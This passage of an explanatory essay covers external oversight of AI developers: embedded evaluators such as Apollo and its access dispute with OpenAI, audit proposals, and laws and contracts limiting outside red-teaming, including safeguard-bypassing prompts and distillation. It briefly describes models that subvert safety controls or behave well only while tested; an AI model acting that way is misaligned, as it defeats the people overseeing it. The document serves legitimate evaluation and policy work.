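Money is another threat to independence. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. But it pays the consultancy Accenture to work as one of its embedded evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company said pooled or government funding would be better. In the trial of environmental auditors, those paid from a common pool reported more accurately, which supports that view. A large consultancy does not depend on one client's fees, though it may still want to keep the client.

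### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November 2026: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its staff to spend four months inside the company. They would investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls. Apollo divided this into four questions:

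1. Does training reward subversion?
2. Can tests provoke it?
3. Does it happen when OpenAI uses the models internally?
4. Could someone detect the reasoning behind it?

By early December the two organisations were arguing in public. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", as quoted in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Chen also objected that Meinke was trying to influence decisions while talks were under way. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company had acted on safety and not merely talked about it.

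If Meinke is right, Apollo could answer part of its first question and little else. Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, judged the access too limited for Apollo to assess the claims it set out to examine. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Nightingale's concern that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Chen's word "initial" implies that OpenAI might widen the access later, in which case the complaint may have come too early.

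The original terms left room for this disagreement because OpenAI had promised "selected" models and training checkpoints, along with relevant data and records, and could decide what to select. A week earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the programme was welcome but fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce negotiated a narrower task, described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It agreed to spend six weeks reviewing the quality of the tests OpenAI uses to detect faults such as deception and manipulation. Evaluators with a small, well-defined task can more easily tell whether they have received what they need, but they will learn less about the company.

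Outsiders learned of the dispute within three weeks of the announcement. Apollo had insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and considered this essential to the pilot. Without such a right, evaluators may have to either accept poor access in silence or withdraw.

### Critics who do not need permission

Gender Shades, the Grok counts and the analysis of the leaked PredPol maps were done without asking the companies for permission, and the companies could not edit the results. Evaluators embedded in a company can see far more but have less freedom to publish.

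| | What they can examine | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| Critics who use public products or records | The released product's behaviour, and any data they can obtain | Accounts and terms of use, but not the report |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff can | Redactions in agreed categories, which METR may criticise |
| Evaluators new to Anthropic | Whatever the company agrees to share | Approval of reports during the early period |
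| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | More than a thousand agent logs, over six days on site | Removal of non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | In dispute | The scope of access, but not Apollo's right to describe its limits |

Critics who can examine only the finished product cannot detect some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident arose so early in development that no test of a final model could have caught it. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts, but an evaluator with access to training records and logs of ordinary use can compare its behaviour there with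 its behaviour in tests.

However, deep access does not make a test valid. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the independence of evaluators. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, by giving them questions as a user would. Such tests reveal little about agents that carry out long tasks with other software.

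Companies also influence which questions evaluators ask. The Apollo and Transluce pilots concern deception, manipulation and loss of control, so they would probably not have found the gender errors in Microsoft's software or counted Grok's sexualised images. Critics measured those harms without permission, and the people harmed had no say in the companies' testing.

Evaluators can sometimes avoid the trade-off when a developer releases a model's weights. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six model evaluations from April 2025 to September 2026, five of which were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other covered the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, which METR could download and test without either company's involvement. METR still could not see how those companies had trained their models or used them internally.

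Critics who work without permission also risk having a company suspend their accounts or invoke its terms of use against them. Researchers writing for Stanford HAI have therefore called for a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to act against good-faith testers.

### A proposal for frontier auditing

In January 2026, before these agreements, Brundage and colleagues had proposed giving auditors access to confidential material under standard rules. Auditors would check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its security and how its leaders make decisions. They would consider the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

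The proposal grades audits on four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the first level, auditors mostly assess one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Publishing an audit's level would tell readers how much to trust it. If OpenAI confined Apollo to one part of one model's training, for example, the audit could hardly qualify for the second level, even if Apollo had many staff on site.

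To reconcile access with publication, the proposal allows for two versions of each report. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full version. The public would get a summary or a redacted version that states the audit's scope, conclusions and reasoning. Companies could correct factual errors but not otherwise influence the findings. The most sensitive material might be limited to a few auditors, who would read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

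This would protect trade secrets while letting someone outside the company's management see what was redacted. Sending the full report to a regulator matters more than sending it to the board, because directors share the company's interest in keeping bad news private. The proposal makes the regulator's copy optional, and if the regulator doesn't get one, the public would have to trust the auditor.

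Brundage and colleagues therefore also want checks on auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm. A non-profit body, with standards approved by the government, would accredit auditors and could withdraw accreditation. The proposal models this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which stand to gain work from such a system but would also be subject to its supervision.

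Standard terms would probably have prevented some of the arguments that autumn, since each evaluator negotiated separately and Apollo's access was still in dispute after its pilot began. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), published before Apollo's own agreement, suggests that evaluators should try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. Both sides can then work out in advance which records would test each claim.

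Companies need an incentive to accept a demanding audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when buying AI for uses such as health and defence, and decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. Developers that wanted a contract or affordable insurance would then have a reason to cooperate. OpenAI argues that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that outside organisations such as Apollo can do so instead.

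A company can also ignore a fault that an audit finds. The Belfer Center compared evaluators of AI with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and verifying the fixes. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors return after serious incidents and major releases, and withdraw conclusions that no longer hold. A company that ignored a fault could then lose its favourable report, but this would cost it money only if a customer, insurer or regulator insisted on the report.

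## Laws and contracts that limit outside testing

METR and Apollo negotiated their access to Anthropic and OpenAI. Most outside critics have only an ordinary account, and they must accept the company's terms to open one.

Lena, a hypothetical researcher at an American university, suspects that a commercial chatbot gives worse housing advice to people who mention that they are immigrants. She plans to invent users with different backgrounds, send 6,000 questions by script and try prompts meant to bypass the chatbot's safeguards. She will then train a small open model on the answers and examine its internals for the cause of any difference.

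### The terms she accepts

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement, which covers its API, makes no general exception for research. Customers may not get around rate limits, bypass safety measures or try to discover the system's underlying components. The agreement appears to allow Lena's ordinary housing questions, but it forbids her attempts to bypass the safeguards. A separate contract, OpenAI's *Education terms*, also forbids users from extracting answers automatically, which would rule out her script.

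The most likely penalty for a researcher who breaks OpenAI's customer agreement is losing her account. OpenAI can suspend a customer without notice, though it undertakes to make reasonable efforts to give it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, also state that people who circumvent safeguards may lose access. A claim for damages is less of a risk, because the agreement normally limits a customer's liability to what they paid in the previous 12 months. However, that limit does not cover wilful misconduct, which might include deliberately bypassing a safeguard. Most disputes go to private arbitration, so they are unlikely to produce a public ruling on what researchers may do.

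*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but it does describe the case of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author, who had found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and the company's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Midjourney also added a warning to its terms for users who knowingly infringe copyright and cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

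Longpre et al. describe enforcement at OpenAI as often lax, but uncertainty can discourage research even when companies rarely act. In informal conversations, fellow researchers told them about choosing less sensitive subjects and sharing findings only with friends. These researchers had all decided to do such work anyway, so their accounts leave out anyone the terms had deterred completely.

In October 2026 Anthropic banned "sustained and needless" abuse of Claude, according to TechSpot's *Being mean to AI could get you banned*. A researcher who studies how chatbots respond to abusive users could not be sure that Anthropic would consider the abuse necessary.

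### Training a replica on the answers

Lena's second problem is that her replica may breach OpenAI's agreement, which gives customers ownership of the answers they receive but forbids them to use those answers to develop models that compete with OpenAI's. The agreement makes exceptions for models that mainly classify or organise data, provided the customer does not distribute them, and for models customised through OpenAI's services. A small chatbot that gives only housing advice might not compete with OpenAI, but the agreement does not define competition, and the exceptions do not mention research.

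Copyright is probably a weaker obstacle. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026) questions whether copyright protects a chatbot's outputs. If it does not, training on them may not be infringement, and the company would then have to rely mainly on its contract.

In 2026 the US government began to treat some distillation as a threat to national security. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In an April memorandum, the White House promised to help American companies defend themselves. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) extended the accusation to six Chinese companies in a joint advisory.

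Officials say the technique itself is legitimate. The September advisory calls it useful in research, and the presidential adviser Michael Kratsios, quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), objects only to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". But these statements do not release Lena from her contract.

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in April, would let the government penalise some breaches of contract. It defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, by getting round access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms that specifically prohibit such training. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, and the president could freeze their American assets. The bill exempts training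 that the model's owner permits, but has no separate exemption for academic research.

As introduced, the bill targets only foreigners, so Lena would be safe. A colleague in Germany who trained the replica might not be, because the bill's definition of an "entity of concern" covers not only companies from China and Russia but any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack, wherever they live. The sanctions are optional, and the government would have little reason to pursue a professor over a small research model, but a cautious university lawyer might still tell the colleague not to take part.

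The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill's aim but argues that sanctions should not depend on private contracts, which differ between companies and change often. She wants the definition to require both account fraud and systematic extraction, and to explicitly protect academic research and security testing. A second bill, described in CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), would ask NIST to write voluntary standards against distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to distinguish attacks from ordinary sharing among open-model developers, which might make it clearer to researchers what counts as an attack.

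### Whether breaking the terms is a crime

The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". For years researchers feared that breaking a website's terms could count as either.

Christian Sandvig, who co-wrote *Auditing Algorithms*, and other researchers challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in court because they wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fictitious applicants and employers. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington held that violating the sites' terms would not by itself be a crime under the act. The judge then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer faced the threat of prosecution. Other courts do not have to follow the decision.

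The next year, the Supreme Court narrowed the law for the whole country in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The court held that, despite his improper purpose, he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. Under the ruling, a user exceeds authorised access only by entering a part of the computer that is closed to them. The court did not decide whether a contract can close off part of a computer or whether only technical barriers can.

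Lena has a valid account, so she is unlikely to commit a crime by asking the chatbot questions that its terms prohibit. She would face more legal risk if the company banned her and she returned under another name. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Lena's study concerns discrimination rather than security, so it may not qualify, and the policy does not stop a company from suing. Companies have already described testing as hacking. Longpre and colleagues recount that when The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss part of the case, arguing that the newspaper had hacked its product to obtain the evidence.

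### Digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. Researchers petitioned for an exemption that would let them investigate bias and other faults in AI, and the Department of Justice wrote in support of legal protection for such work.

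In 2024, the Librarian of Congress refused to grant researchers an exemption from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, partly because the Copyright Office thought their usual methods did not need one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* lists three methods that the office considered outside Section 1201: using prompts to bypass safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests.

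This helps Lena, whose methods are on the list. But the decision interprets only one law, and each of the three methods can still break a contract. Opening a new account after a ban also carries a risk under computer-crime law, as *Power Ventures* illustrates. Researchers who need to break encryption to examine a model remain exposed to liability unless their work qualifies for the separate exemption for security research. They can ask for an exemption again in the next round, due in 2027.

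### Trade secrets

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, reverse engineering a product to learn a trade secret is not in itself improper. This rule protects work like Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction of COMPAS from public scores and manuals. Lena has less protection because she signed a contract that forbids reverse engineering, and courts may disagree about whether breaking it makes her methods improper.

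The scale of copying can also matter. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could lawfully look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court held that taking so many might amount to stealing the database. Lena's 6,000 answers reveal far less about a chatbot than those quotes revealed about the database, but a company could make a similar argument against a larger replica.

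Secrecy has obstructed critics mostly by letting companies refuse to answer questions, as Northpointe did when asked about the weights in COMPAS. Employees and invited evaluators face a greater risk of lawsuits than outside critics because they have promised to keep what they see confidential.

### The safe harbour proposal

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue good-faith researchers. It would treat their testing as authorised under computer-crime law, make no claim against them for bypassing digital locks, and waive any terms that prohibited the research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an appeal against suspensions, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research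 merely because the results might harm its interests.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, avoid harming users or disrupting the service, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

A company would not have the final say on whether someone had acted in good faith. Researchers would have to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary, so a criminal could not gain protection just by claiming to do research. The promises could not protect anyone from prosecution. For example, deliberately generating child sexual abuse images to test a model can be a crime whatever the company has agreed to.

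More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. Companies have adopted only parts of it.

| | What it protects | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and Anthropic, as of March 2024 | Traditional security research | The company alone decides who acted in good faith |
| Cohere, as of March 2024 | Stress tests and attacks on its API, if researchers disclose flaws properly | No explicit legal promise |
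| OpenAI, as of March 2024 | Security research, plus research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety | Unclear which activities qualify |
| HackerOne's framework, January 2026 | Good-faith testing of AI systems owned by companies that adopt it | Each company must choose to adopt it |

The proposal's clearest result is that OpenAI widened its policy after reading an early draft. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published the proposers' summary, says such policies cover only security, with OpenAI and Cohere as the two partial exceptions. In February 2025, Stanford HAI found that none of the seven developers in the original study offered comprehensive protection yet.

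HackerOne runs programmes through which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), companies that adopt HackerOne's framework agree not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from their terms, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. If the chatbot's owner had adopted the framework, Lena could test the safeguards with much less risk, though it is less clear that she could train her replica.

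### Reporting a flaw, and revealing the test

Suppose Lena finds that the chatbot does give immigrants worse advice. Many companies' reporting channels are for security flaws, and it may be unclear who should receive a report of discrimination. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard report form for AI flaws, company programmes that accept reports of all kinds of flaw, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system would help because the same flaw often appears in several companies' models. The researchers who extracted whole books, for example, had to notify four companies separately.

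The report would show the company how Lena had tested its product, and much of this would already be on its servers, since it receives every question she sends. With this information, the company could easily fix only the cases she had tested. OpenAI's business agreement bars the company from using customers' questions to improve its services without their consent, but lets it use them to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Lena could not check whether the company kept to those limits.

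She can reduce the problem by holding back some questions for a re-test, though the company will see these too once she uses them. With an open-weight model, she could run every test on her own computers. Applying to a company's research programme may also reveal a study before it starts. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers instead, which could keep the details from the company until testing begins.

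### What European law adds

EU law gives researchers some rights to company data, but these rights mostly concern online platforms. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must let qualifying researchers use data that is already public on their services. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data to study serious risks to society. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets.

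The European Commission has enforced these rights to some extent. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data, in part through terms that prohibited them from collecting it automatically. The colleague could therefore use the act to study the pictures that Grok posts on X, but it would not entitle him to Grok's weights or to ask it unlimited questions. The act covers a chatbot that is not part of a large platform only if the Commission designates the chatbot, or its search function, as a very large service in its own right.

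The EU's AI Act applies to models directly but gives most access to regulators. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation for the authorities. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Researchers have no right to be appointed or to request an evaluation.

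A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act comes closer to a safe harbour. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to those models to help monitor them after release. They promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for good-faith testing or publication, not to train on the test questions without permission, and not to delay publication by more than 30 working days, except in unusual cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code and xAI signed the safety chapter, but Meta refused. The developers still select the evaluators, and the chapter deals with severe, large-scale risks, so a study of housing advice might not qualify.

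### Would narrower rules be enough?

Companies have good reasons for some limits, including privacy. A tester may uncover personal information, as the researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data did. The safe harbour's rule that researchers must stop testing when this happens would protect people, but it would also have prevented that team from measuring how often the problem occurred. The European code has a better rule for such measurements. It lets evaluators collect the private data they need if they do not spread it and they delete it as soon as they can.

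Misuse is harder to deal with, because Lena's prompts for bypassing safeguards may look exactly like a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues suggest giving trusted universities their own API keys and making them responsible for what their researchers do. That would let a company distinguish Lena from an anonymous attacker without reviewing her study. But this would do little for an independent artist such as Southen, and a company might choose only universities friendly to it. An independent appeal against suspensions would help the people left out. A 90-day delay before publication would give companies time to fix a flaw before criminals learned of it.

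Anthropic warns that copied models can lose the original's safeguards and that copying lets competitors acquire capabilities cheaply. But the campaigns it described collected more than 2,600 times as many exchanges as Lena needs, a difference large enough to make a narrower rule on copying practical. Work by Gudibande and colleagues suggests that about 6,000 answers can be enough to imitate a chatbot on one narrow task, and that imitation does little to transfer its general abilities. OpenAI could extend its exception for undistributed classifiers to small research replicas, and let other researchers inspect the replicas on request to check the results.

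Maldonado's test, which requires both fraud and systematic extraction, would also spare most researchers, but Lena's invented users could cause trouble. Discrimination audits have relied on fictitious people since long before chatbots, yet under the House bill, officials could treat coordinated use of several accounts as evidence of an attack. She could avoid the problem by registering her test accounts with her university, which would confirm who controlled them if the company asked.

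None of these rules would satisfy a company that mainly wants to avoid damaging findings. Southen's research exposed Midjourney to possible copyright claims, and better protection for users' privacy or the company's technology would not have removed that risk. The promise not to restrict research for harming the company's interests addresses this problem, but a company with much to hide has the least reason to make it voluntarily.
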